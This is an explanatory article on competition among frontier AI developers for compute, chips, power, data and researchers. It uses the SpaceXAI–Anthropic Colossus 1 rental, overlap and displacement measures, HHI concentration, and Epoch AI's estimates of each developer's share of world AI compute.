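# How much frontier AI developers compete for the same chips, power, data and people

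## What it means to compete for an input

A frontier AI developer is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These developers need advanced chips, factory capacity to make the chips, electricity, data center sites, training data and skilled researchers. They compete for customers and often for these inputs, but a developer's competitors for customers are not always its competitors for inputs. For example, on May 6, 2026, SpaceXAI, the part of the rocket company SpaceX that develops the Grok models, agreed to rent a data center called Colossus 1 to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok. SpaceXAI had built the site in Memphis, Tennessee, for its own models when it was named xAI.

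SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) reports that Colossus 1 contains over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most of the world's AI computation. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* adds that the site has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and that Anthropic would be able to use all of it within the month. Anthropic badly needed the capacity. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but had grown at an eightyfold rate in the first quarter of 2026.

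*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings, reports that the arrangement soon expanded beyond the one building to SpaceX's larger site, Colossus II. The price will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, according to the newsletter. Claude and Grok have competed for the same users throughout.

Anthropic depends on other competitors in the same way. It rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites a warning in the company's share prospectus that these suppliers develop their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs". All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its models.

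### From wafer to model

An AI chip begins as a silicon wafer, a thin disc on which a manufacturer prints many copies of a processor designed by another company, such as Nvidia or Google. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most leading chips. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit; TSMC's version is called CoWoS. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging capacity can limit the number of finished chips, even when the other two are plentiful.

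Assemblers then mount the finished chips in servers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, points out that a chip vendor records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be an assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. Installation takes further weeks or months, so chips that Nvidia has sold may not be in use yet.

The servers need a building with power, cooling and a fast network between machines. Once the building is running, its owner can use the machines or sell access to them through a cloud contract, which lets the customer run its software on hardware the owner keeps. The customer gets AI compute, the computing capacity of AI chips. Developers use it for research experiments, training models, and inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

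Data and researchers enter the chain near the training run. Researchers decide which experiments to run, how to train the model and what to train it on. The training run then processes the data, such as text, computer code, images and records of people carrying out tasks. Data and researchers are supplied separately from chips, so a developer may have plenty of chips but be short of data or researchers, or the reverse.

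It is debatable whether chips and power matter more than data and people. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, names chip manufacturing, data centers and power generation as the key constraints on the growth of AI, but not data or researchers. SpaceX was asking investors to pay for physical infrastructure at the time, so it had an incentive to emphasize those constraints.

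### Rivalry, scarcity and substitution

An input is rivalrous if using it makes it unavailable to others. A GPU that is answering a Claude user's question cannot train Grok at the same time. A text file is not rivalrous, because any number of developers can train on copies of it without leaving less for the others.

An input is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. SpaceX owns the social network X and describes its access to the roughly 350 million posts made there each day as proprietary. Giving Anthropic a copy of those posts would not reduce the data available for Grok, but SpaceX can decline to provide one. A developer can therefore lack an input even when nobody has used it up. Chips are both rivalrous and excludable, while a published research paper is neither.

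An input is scarce here when buyers want more of it at the going price than sellers can deliver. Server racks are rivalrous but not scarce, because a developer that loses one can order another. AI compute in 2026 is both rivalrous and scarce. In June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity could "easily be redeployed to other customers" because frontier compute was short, according to correspondence that Cape Fear Advisors quoted. SpaceX was explaining why it had not filed the contracts, so it had a motive to play down its dependence on one customer. But Anthropic's decision to take much more capacity by October suggests that compute was in fact short.

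The binding input is the one whose shortage limits output now, so that more of the others would add little. For Anthropic in the spring of 2026 this was compute for inference. On the day it announced the Colossus 1 agreement it doubled the five-hour usage limits on most paid plans for Claude Code, its programming tool, and lifted a separate restriction at peak hours. Customers had been waiting for capacity, not for a better model. (Anthropic credited its other recent compute deals as well, so the change was not the work of Colossus 1 alone.)

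SpaceXAI had a different problem in the same building. It had GPUs there but lacked a way to make them work together with the rest of its fleet. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the company ran into delays in passing data between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away. Aging network equipment and a mix of Nvidia chip generations made the delays worse. Whether an input is a constraint depends on who is using it and for what, so a site can be worth more to a competitor than to the company that built it.

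Two inputs are substitutes if one can take the place of the other. Anthropic runs its work on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so a shortage of one kind doesn't necessarily stop its work. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported by Forlini, the software that assigns work to different chips across different clouds took "years of significant investment to build". For a developer without such software, the same chips are much poorer substitutes because it can't switch between them as easily.

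Complements are inputs that developers need together, so a shortage of one lowers the value of the other. Chips and electricity are the clearest example, since a GPU can't run without power. SpaceXAI wrote in its May announcement, in a passage promoting data centers in orbit, that the compute needed for the next generation of AI systems was outpacing the power, land and cooling available on Earth.

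### Three questions in place of one

Saying that two developers "compete for compute" can mean that they use the same input, that one's use reduces what the other can get, or that this loss changes what the other can build. People often treat evidence that developers use the same input as proof that one is changing what the other can build.

Whether two developers use the same input depends on which stage of the supply chain is considered. A developer that uses only Google's TPUs and one that uses only Nvidia's GPUs have no chip in common, but both kinds of chip need advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging, so the two developers may depend on the same factories. Developers can also use the same input without competing for it, as when they all train on the same public web page.

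Within a single data center, one developer's use clearly leaves less for another, since an hour of GPU time that Anthropic uses at Colossus 1 is unavailable for Grok. It is less clear who ends up with less computing overall, because SpaceX told the regulator that it could use the capacity for its own models or sell it to other customers. If SpaceX would otherwise have sold it, another buyer lost the capacity and SpaceXAI gave up nothing it would have used. Over time, one developer's gain may reduce what the others get by less than the full amount, or eventually not at all, because SpaceX can spend the rent on new data centers and large orders give chip makers a reason to expand.

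In May, the loss did not seem to affect what SpaceXAI could build. Axios reported that xAI would keep running on its other supercomputer, and Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted SpaceX's statement that its next model, Grok 5, was in training at Colossus II. Some observers had read the deal as a sign that the company was giving up on Grok. Willison at first called this a misconception because xAI was keeping the larger site for its own work, but in June he added that Anthropic had booked capacity there too and that Google had become a customer.

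Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reported that by November rent from the two companies had come to supply more than half of SpaceX's income, and that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, was sidelining internal projects such as Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. Musk had also warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting GPUs. The rentals appear to have set back SpaceX's own AI products. But the same facts would also fit if SpaceX rented out its compute because it had already fallen behind. A company that doubts it can catch up has good reason to rent out its machines, and Musk was warning that rental might prove more profitable than developing new AI.

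### Who the developers are, and whose chips they use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five leading developers, which differ considerably in how they get their compute.

| Developer | Parent company | Usual source of compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | None | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google, with Microsoft and SpaceX as further suppliers |
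| Google DeepMind | Google (Alphabet) | Uses a share of its parent's chips |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Uses a share of its parent's chips; Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Uses its parent's chips; SpaceX rents out part of the fleet |

Microsoft and Amazon also train their own large models, though Epoch AI judges their internal groups to be much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. US export controls keep Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba from getting the best American chips through official channels. These developers rely in part on a separate supply, which includes Huawei's processors, but they can also rent capacity from data centers outside China, where American developers are customers too.

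A frontier developer that is part of a larger company gets only some of that company's chips. Google divides its compute among Google DeepMind, its other businesses, such as search and advertising, and its cloud customers, which include Anthropic. A chip that Google buys may therefore go to Google DeepMind, to a search feature or to a company that competes with Google DeepMind. Meta likewise needs large amounts of compute to choose the posts and advertisements it shows people. Figures for Google or Meta as a whole overstate the compute available to their frontier developers, and outsiders can only estimate by how much.

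Similarly, the company that owns a chip may not be the one that uses it. Epoch AI counts rented chips toward the cloud company in its figures for owners and toward the developer in its figures for users, so Colossus 1 counts toward SpaceX in the first set and Anthropic in the second. Adding the two sets together would count the same chips twice. The user decides what the chips do during the contract, but the owner can decide who gets the capacity when it ends. In a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic has begun to sign five-year leases with partners that will find the sites, secure the power and manage the buildings. These long leases bring Anthropic closer to an owner's control without making it the owner.

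### Shortages of months and shortages of years

How much a shortage matters also depends on how long it lasts, and some parts of the supply chain can expand much faster than others. SpaceX brought the first cluster of Colossus online in 122 days, inside an existing factory, and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91. Its prospectus compares these figures with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on a new site. The comparison favors SpaceX because converting a factory is a smaller job than building on bare ground, but it shows how much build times can vary even among data centers. New chip factories and large power plants usually take several years.

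The acute part of Anthropic's shortage in the spring of 2026 was of the shorter kind. Demand had exceeded a forecast, and a building full of working GPUs could close much of the gap within weeks. Anthropic had already arranged more capacity with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, but none of it would start to arrive until 2027. The rental helped cover the gap until then by moving chips from one developer to another, without adding to the world's supply. If wafers, memory or power stay short for years, deals like this one can only change which developer goes without.

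## How overlap and rivalry are measured

Overlap is how far two developers share suppliers, and rivalry is how much one loses when the other gains, so each needs its own measure. Nobody seems to have published either figure for frontier AI developers, but standard economic theory offers a way to work out both. The examples use imaginary developers, A and B, and made-up numbers.

### Shared suppliers

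The overlap index compares where two developers buy. For each supplier, take the share of A's purchases that comes from it and the share of B's, keep the smaller of the two, and add up the results:

overlap = Σ min(a_k, b_k)

Here a_k is the share of A's purchases that comes from supplier k, b_k is the same share for B, and Σ sums over all suppliers. The result is 0 if the two have no supplier in common and 1 if they divide their purchases identically.

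Suppose developer A buys only Nvidia chips, while developer B buys 50% Google TPUs, 30% Amazon Trainium chips and 20% Nvidia chips. Nvidia is the only supplier they share, and the smaller of their two Nvidia shares is B's 20%, so their overlap is 0.2. But all of these chips need advanced packaging, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts TSMC's share of that step at about 90%. If TSMC packages nearly all the chips that A and B buy, their overlap in packaging is close to 1.

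Both figures are correct. A delay to an Nvidia product would hurt A seriously and B only slightly, as the 0.2 suggests, while a fire at the packaging plant would hurt them about equally. For competition, the relevant figure is the one for the layer where supply is short. If Nvidia could design and sell any number of chips but the packaging plant had a year of orders waiting, that would be the figure near 1.

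A cruder method is to count suppliers without weighting them by spending. A and B use three chip suppliers between them and share one, so their overlap is one third. If A spends 1% of its budget on a trial of TPUs and another 1% on Trainium, the count rises to three out of three, although A has hardly changed what it buys. The overlap index rises only from 0.2 to 0.22.

Economists who study innovation have long compared firms in a similar way. In 1986 Adam Jaffe measured how close two companies' research was by listing the share of each company's patents in every technical field and computing the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The cosine for the chip purchases of A and B (before A's trials) is 0.32. The overlap index is easier to interpret, since a value of 0.2 means that a fifth of each developer's purchases matches the other's.

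*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing real data of this kind. It maps relationships between organizations using more than 13,000 public documents. The researchers started with 36 model developers, searched the web for each one's deals and partnerships month by month from November 2022, and used a language model to extract every relationship it found. After filtering, the map had 4,520 organizations and 37,472 ties. An algorithm then sorted the organizations into communities whose members share many of the same partners. It placed OpenAI with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon. Google and Meta were in two further communities.

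About 55% of the ties run from one community to another, so the division into communities doesn't show that these developers draw on separate supplies. Among chip and computing ties, Nvidia has the most partners outside its own community, with 165, followed by AMD with 48. The map also counts relationships rather than purchases, so a pilot project can weigh as much as a contract worth billions. It is good evidence of who deals with whom, but it can't provide the shares used in the overlap index.

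Even with perfect purchase data, the overlap index would leave out how much each company buys. Two start-ups that each buy ten servers from Nvidia have an overlap of 1, and so do two developers that each buy a million chips from it. The start-ups have no noticeable effect on each other. Whether one buyer's purchase leaves another worse off depends on how large the buyers are, how they respond to price, and whether the supplier can make more.

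### What B gives up when A buys more

The displacement ratio is the number of units B gives up for each extra unit A obtains. It follows from textbook supply and demand. In a market with a single price, if A buys one more unit whatever the price, the price rises slightly. Sellers then produce a little more, and every other buyer cuts back a little, until supply and demand match again.

Call total sales Q and the proportional rise in price x. The supply elasticity e is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%, so sellers add e·Q·x units. Each other buyer i has a market share s_i and a demand elasticity of size r_i, the percentage by which it cuts its purchases when the price rises by 1%. It gives up r_i·s_i·Q·x units. A's extra unit has to come either from new production or from these cuts:

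1 = Q·x·(e + Σ r_i·s_i)

The sum covers all buyers except A. B's own cut is r_B·s_B·Q·x. Dividing it by the right-hand side of the equation, which equals 1, removes Q and x:

units B gives up per unit A gains = r_B·s_B / (e + Σ r_i·s_i)

Suppose A has 12% of the market, B has 10%, and every r is 1. The buyers other than A then have 88%, so the sum is 0.88. If supply is fixed, e is 0 and B gives up 0.10/0.88, or about 0.11 units. If e is 2, B gives up 0.10/2.88, or about 0.035 units.

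| Source of A's extra unit | Supply fixed (e = 0) | Supply responsive (e = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from B | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| Taken from all other buyers | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| New production | 0 | 0.69 |

Even if A and B have identical suppliers, and so an overlap of 1, B loses at most about a ninth of a unit, because the other buyers make up most of the market and absorb most of the loss. B's loss is measured against what it would otherwise have bought, so in a fast-growing market B's purchases can rise every quarter even while A's buying holds them down.

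The formula strictly holds only for small purchases, but it is close for large ones. If A doubled its purchases and supply were fixed, B would still give up 0.11 units for each unit A gained. With e at 2 instead, B would give up 0.033 units.

New factories and power plants take years to build, so e is close to 0 over a few weeks and much higher over a decade. A displacement ratio therefore means little without a stated time period.

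B's response to price matters as much as B's size. A developer that urgently needs chips will pay more before it cuts back, particularly if it can't easily use other chips or researchers' labor instead. If B's r is only 0.2 while everyone else's is 1, B gives up just 0.025 units with fixed supply, and buyers with tighter budgets give up the rest. But B pays the higher price on everything it buys at the market rate, so even a low displacement ratio can leave B with meaningfully less money to spend on other things.

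The shares also have to be measured across everyone who buys the input. *Buyer Power*, an article on antitrust policy, explains that the firms competing to buy an input need not be the ones competing to sell the final product. B's share of AI chips is its share of everything the chip makers sell, including sales to banks and governments that will never train a frontier model. For electricity, the other buyers include steelworks and households. Leaving such buyers out makes B look larger and exaggerates its loss. If A and B were the only two buyers and supply were fixed, the ratio would be exactly 1.

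The formula doesn't apply to Colossus 1, even though it looks like that extreme case, because Anthropic got it through an agreement with the owner, not by bidding up a market price.

Antitrust economists have a close relative of the displacement ratio. Stucke, in a presentation also titled *Buyer Power*, gives Roger Blair and Jeffrey Harrison's buying power index, which measures how far a large buyer can move the market away from the competitive result:

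buying power = s / (ε + η(1 − s))

Here s is the buyer's market share, ε is the supply elasticity and η is the demand elasticity of the other buyers. If all the other buyers have the same elasticity, the denominator is the same as in the displacement ratio. For A, the index is about 0.14 with fixed supply and 0.04 with a supply elasticity of 2.

A buyer with little buying power can still displace other buyers. A buyer with 1% of the market has almost no power over the price, but if supply is fixed, every extra unit it takes reduces someone else's purchases. Courts are concerned with buying power, and Stucke mentions a US district court that dismissed a claim because the buyer's share, about 40%, was too low. So an input can be short and highly rivalrous in a market where no buyer would count as powerful under antitrust law.

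The elasticities are difficult to estimate from real purchases because prices and purchases tend to rise together when demand is growing. A simple comparison would then suggest that buyers want more because the price has gone up. To avoid this error, a researcher needs a price change caused only by supply, such as one that follows an accident at a factory.

Researchers who study recycling face a similar problem when they ask how much newly smelted aluminum each extra ton of recycled metal displaces. Zink, Geyer and Startz (2017), in *Toward Estimating Displaced Primary Production from Recycling*, found that one-for-one displacement was unlikely at first and even less likely in the long term, and that displacement could be zero or negative. They also had trouble estimating it. The comparison with AI is loose, because recycling adds supply while A's order adds demand, but it is a good reason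 not to assume that one developer's gain is another's equal loss. Negative displacement is also possible in AI, since A's order might pay for a new plant that later serves B more cheaply than the old ones did.

### Why concentrated sellers are a separate matter

Studies of AI supply often report the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares. For three sellers with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the HHI is 3,600 + 900 + 100 = 4,600. A single seller gives the maximum, 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same HHI, which is about 2.2 in this example. US antitrust agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

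Sources often group the smallest sellers as "other". Akimitsu includes this group in the market total but doesn't square its share, so the result is a lower bound. If the last 10% in the example were such a group, the reported HHI would be 4,500.

The HHI measures concentration among sellers, and the displacement ratio doesn't include it. A sole seller with a half-empty factory has an HHI of 10,000, but it can fill A's order without taking anything from B. If ten equal sellers are all at full capacity, the HHI is only 1,000, yet every unit A obtains comes from another buyer. Advanced packaging has an HHI of 8,100 in Akimitsu's figures, but that alone doesn't establish that packaging is short, or which developer would go without if it were.

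Concentration is also an unreliable sign of market power, which is a seller's ability to keep its price above its cost. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, argues that concentration results from competition rather than causing it, so it can occur when competition is weak or strong.

The usual reading of the HHI comes from the Cournot model, in which sellers of an identical product each choose how much to produce. In that model a seller's margin, as a fraction of the price, equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand. Averaging over all sellers, weighted by their shares, gives

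average margin = HHI / elasticity of demand

with the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1. An HHI of 0.46 and a demand elasticity of 2 would mean an average margin of 23% of the price. In this model more concentration does mean more market power.

Syverson counters with a model in which sellers have different costs and offer partly interchangeable products. If customers become more willing to switch, sales move from high-cost sellers to low-cost ones, so concentration rises while margins fall. Similarly, if AI developers wrote software that ran equally well on GPUs and TPUs, chip sales might become concentrated in the cheapest chip even as sellers had to cut their margins.

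Akimitsu summarizes two other articles from 2019. In one, Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned against inferring market power directly from concentration and argued that each industry must be studied separately. In the other, Carl Shapiro argued that a national figure may not match any market in which buyers choose, and that concentration can rise even in a well-defined market because efficient firms win customers. Syverson gives the example of a restaurant chain that opens branches in many towns, which makes the industry more concentrated nationally while giving each town more choice. National figures for electricity could mislead in a similar way, because a data center needs power at its own site.

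Akimitsu replies that steps such as advanced packaging have few or no ready substitutes, so a high HHI there reflects a real bottleneck rather than a badly drawn market. This is a fair answer about where to draw the market, but it doesn't address how sellers will use their position. Demirer and Rubens (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power*, conclude that whether buyer power or seller power distorts a market depends mainly on the elasticity of supply relative to that of final customers' demand, and the HHI includes neither elasticity.

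An HHI also depends on what the shares are shares of. Cen and colleagues computed one for ties between companies that involve chips and computing, and got 0.054, or 540 on the usual scale. This doesn't conflict with the 8,100 for packaging, which is based on output rather than ties. Their results over time are harder to interpret. They conclude that concentration in the AI supply chain has risen, and the share of ties held by the top tenth of companies did trend upward. But they also report that the equivalent number of equal-sized companies trended upward, which would mean less concentration.

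### Signs that an input is scarce

Nobody outside the market knows the elasticities well, so most evidence of rivalry is indirect. Rising prices are the most familiar kind. In the example with fixed supply, a purchase by A equal to 1% of the market raises the price by 1.1% if every r is 1, and by 5.7% if every r is 0.2. A sharp price rise after a modest order therefore suggests that supply is tight and that buyers have few alternatives. GPU rental price indexes can provide such evidence for AI compute.

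Prices also rise for other reasons. By Akimitsu's figures, copper rose from an average of about $6,175 a metric ton in 2020 to about $13,070 in the first half of 2026, but data centers are only one of many sources of demand. Gallium, a metal that some chips need, became much more expensive outside China because China cut supply by restricting exports and then banning sales to the United States, not because one buyer outbid another.

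A stable price is also poor evidence that supply is secure when an input is essential but makes up very little of a product's cost. A 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. Gallium's share of a chip's cost is negligible, so even a large rise in its price barely affects the chip's buyer, but running out of gallium would stop production.

If a seller keeps its price steady, a shortage appears as a queue. In the United States, a typical new power plant now waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from less than two years in 2008, according to figures that Akimitsu cites. Queues can overstate demand, since a company may apply in several places for one project. The seller also decides who loses. If it fills A's extra order and cuts everyone else's by the same proportion, B gives up 0.11 units, just as in the example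 with fixed supply. If it serves customers with long-term contracts first, B may lose nothing or get nothing, depending on its contract.

The share of a plant's capacity that customers have already reserved can be more informative, particularly when those customers are known. If a packaging plant has sold 98% of next year's output, a newcomer can buy little of it at any ordinary price. But some reserved capacity may go unused. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for its reservation whether or not it uses it, and a cautious buyer may reserve more than it needs.

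Refused orders are the most direct evidence of a shortage, because they show a customer willing to pay the going price and unable to buy, but neither buyer nor seller has much reason to publicize them. Order sizes also become unreliable in a shortage, because a developer that expects to receive half of what it asks for has good reason to ask for double. Even a confirmed refusal doesn't prove that chips are scarce, since a cloud company that trains its own models might turn away another developer for strategic reasons while it still has machines to spare. This is part of what Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about.

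### What the public data leave out

The overlap index needs each developer's purchases by supplier, which developers almost certainly know but rarely publish. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), frontier developers probably track their compute meticulously, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead. Outsiders can make estimates from spending, but these don't show in any detail how the developers use the compute. Suppliers' accounts don't provide the missing figures either. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies don't separate AI revenue from other cloud revenue.

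Public announcements are a poor substitute for contracts. In the data that Cen and colleagues gathered, the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI appears in 35 documents for April 2026, so adding up news reports could count the same deal many times. Requiring a second source would undercount ties, because about 80% of those in a given month appear in only one document.

Reported amounts can also differ. In early February 2026, one outlet described a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a figure that Nvidia's chief executive said was "never a commitment". On the same day, another outlet reported that Nvidia was close to investing about $20 billion.

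Spending commitments can overlap, just as counts of chip owners and chip users can. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Microsoft will presumably spend part of that money on chips, so its chip orders cover some of the same capacity as OpenAI's commitment.

Some announced capacity doesn't exist yet and may never exist. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $14 billion on Nvidia chips in 2026, but only if Nvidia could sell its H200 processor in China. Cen and colleagues label such deals "proposed" rather than "established". When they checked 50 entries by hand, 45 were right in every field they examined, four couldn't be checked, and one established deal was wrongly labeled "proposed". Even an established deal may be for a data center that hasn't been built. Such a deal takes no chips from competitors today,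 but it may already have secured a place in the queue for power or for a future factory's output.

Akimitsu deals with uneven data by giving every figure one of four grades. A figure is measured if it comes from a direct count, derived if it follows from measured parts, modeled if it rests on stated assumptions, and a proxy if it stands in for something else. Cloud revenue shares, for example, are a proxy for each company's installed computing capacity. By that standard, most public estimates of a developer's chip purchases would be modeled or proxies.

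Uncertainty about how quickly factories can make more chips affects estimates of displacement more than errors in market shares do, and even a precise count of every developer's chips would not resolve it. Raising the supply elasticity from 0 to 2 cuts B's loss per unit by more than two thirds. With fixed supply, that loss would be 0.09 or 0.14 instead of 0.11 if B's share were 8% or 12% instead of 10%.

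## How much of the world's AI compute each developer uses

At the end of 2025, the five leading frontier AI developers together used roughly 40% to 50% of the AI compute operating in the world. OpenAI, probably the largest user among them, used about 11% to 15% of the world total. Developers don't publish counts of their chips, so Epoch AI estimated these figures from disclosures of electrical power, financial filings, analysts' reports and its own study of large data centers.

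The unit of compute here is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100e. Peak speed is an imperfect measure of performance because some jobs depend more on memory or on the network between chips. A developer "uses" chips if they are operational and available to it, although some may sit idle at times.

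### From megawatts to chips

OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into a number of chips.

The gigawatts most likely measure the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other building needs, in which case the equipment's power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After also allowing for rounding and error, the median estimate for the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts.

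The model then estimates which chips drew that power. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so the model assumes that the chips OpenAI adds each year match the mix Nvidia sold, after a delay for installation. For example, if Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, and OpenAI added 100 megawatts, the model would assign 60 megawatts to the first chip and 40 to the second, which makes 40,000 of each.

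Finally, the model converts the chips to H100e. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment need about 1,450 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s or 1,210 if they are GB200s, so the estimate depends considerably on the assumed mix. The result for OpenAI is 1.74 million H100e.

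Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It used these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divided by the price of a GPU-hour. For December 2025 this gave 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the estimate from power. The gap was larger for December 2024, with 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures, which describe a particular date and need fewer assumptions.

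The estimate for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Because OpenAI may have been biased, the model uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for the Nvidia chips and TPUs in the rest of the fleet. The result is 1.19 million H100e. Raising Trainium2's share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate from 1.30 million to 1.11 million, so an error in the mix would not change it much.

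Amazon's data centers offer some support for this figure. Its Project Rainier campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also uses held about 200,000. Anthropic's spending fits less well. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, or 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo put its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per unit of capacity because it rents so many Trainium chips and TPUs. If those factors don't fully explain the gap, 1.19 million may be too high.

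SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate because SpaceX has published chip counts for its own sites. Colossus 1 and the first phase of Colossus II came to 554,000 H100e, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 for rented capacity and smaller sites. It also assumes a one-in-three chance that part of the second phase of Colossus II was running by December 31. The documentation gives a median of 635,000 and the data announcement gave 615,000, a difference too small to affect any comparison here.

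### Google's and Meta's chips

For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI estimates the parent company's whole fleet first and the division's share afterward.

Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, three quarters of it in TPUs. About 3.4 million was probably running, and the rest was in storage, in transit or awaiting installation. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. But that half includes some of Google DeepMind's work, because Google Cloud sells businesses access to the Gemini models. The model gives Google DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

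0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

Applied to the running chips, this comes to about 1.58 million H100e.

Both percentages involve a lot of guesswork. One clue is a line in the accounts of Google's parent, Alphabet, that consists mostly of shared AI research and came to $16.8 billion in 2025, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion of research and development spending. Another clue suggests a higher share for Google DeepMind. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that training there took about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's even split, because training is not part of Google Cloud and only 10% of Google's compute would be left for consumer use of Gemini, advertising, search and everything else outside the cloud business. Each ten percentage points added to Google DeepMind's share raises the estimate of its compute by about 340,000 H100e,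 more than half of SpaceXAI's total.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which about 1.7 million were running. Besides frontier AI, Meta mainly uses this compute for recommender systems, which choose posts and advertisements. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes those systems, but later in the year it turned sharply toward frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that Meta Superintelligence Labs uses 52% of the running compute, with a range of 33% to 81%, and calls its own reasoning "vibe-sy". Adding about 91,000 H100e of rented capacity brings the lab's total to about 1.0 million.

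### Which rankings hold up

Each model runs many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. These are Epoch AI's results for December 2025.

| Developer | Median (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | What its power figures include |
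| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power figure comes from a competitor |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | When Colossus II expanded |

OpenAI has the highest median, but its interval lies entirely inside Google DeepMind's, so either could have been first. The order of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta Superintelligence Labs is uncertain, though Meta was probably not first. SpaceXAI was probably fifth, because its interval is below those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and overlaps only the bottom of Meta's.

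The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap too, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had much more compute. Epoch AI has other evidence for this, as OpenAI had raised about 50% more money by 2025. Overlap can also make the order of two developers look less certain than it is when their estimates share a source of error. If chips take longer to install than assumed in the model, the figures for Google and Meta both fall, and their order may not change.

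The comparison also depends on how a developer's compute is defined. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and this could use up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI didn't pay for it. Anthropic's total includes the compute that cloud companies use to sell Claude, because Anthropic does pay for that.

### Shares of the world total

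Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but not all of it was in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating total in December at about 16 million H100e if chips start running one quarter after they are sold (so only sales through September count), and about 12 million if they take two quarters.

| Share of operating compute | One-quarter delay | Two-quarter delay |
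|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 10% |
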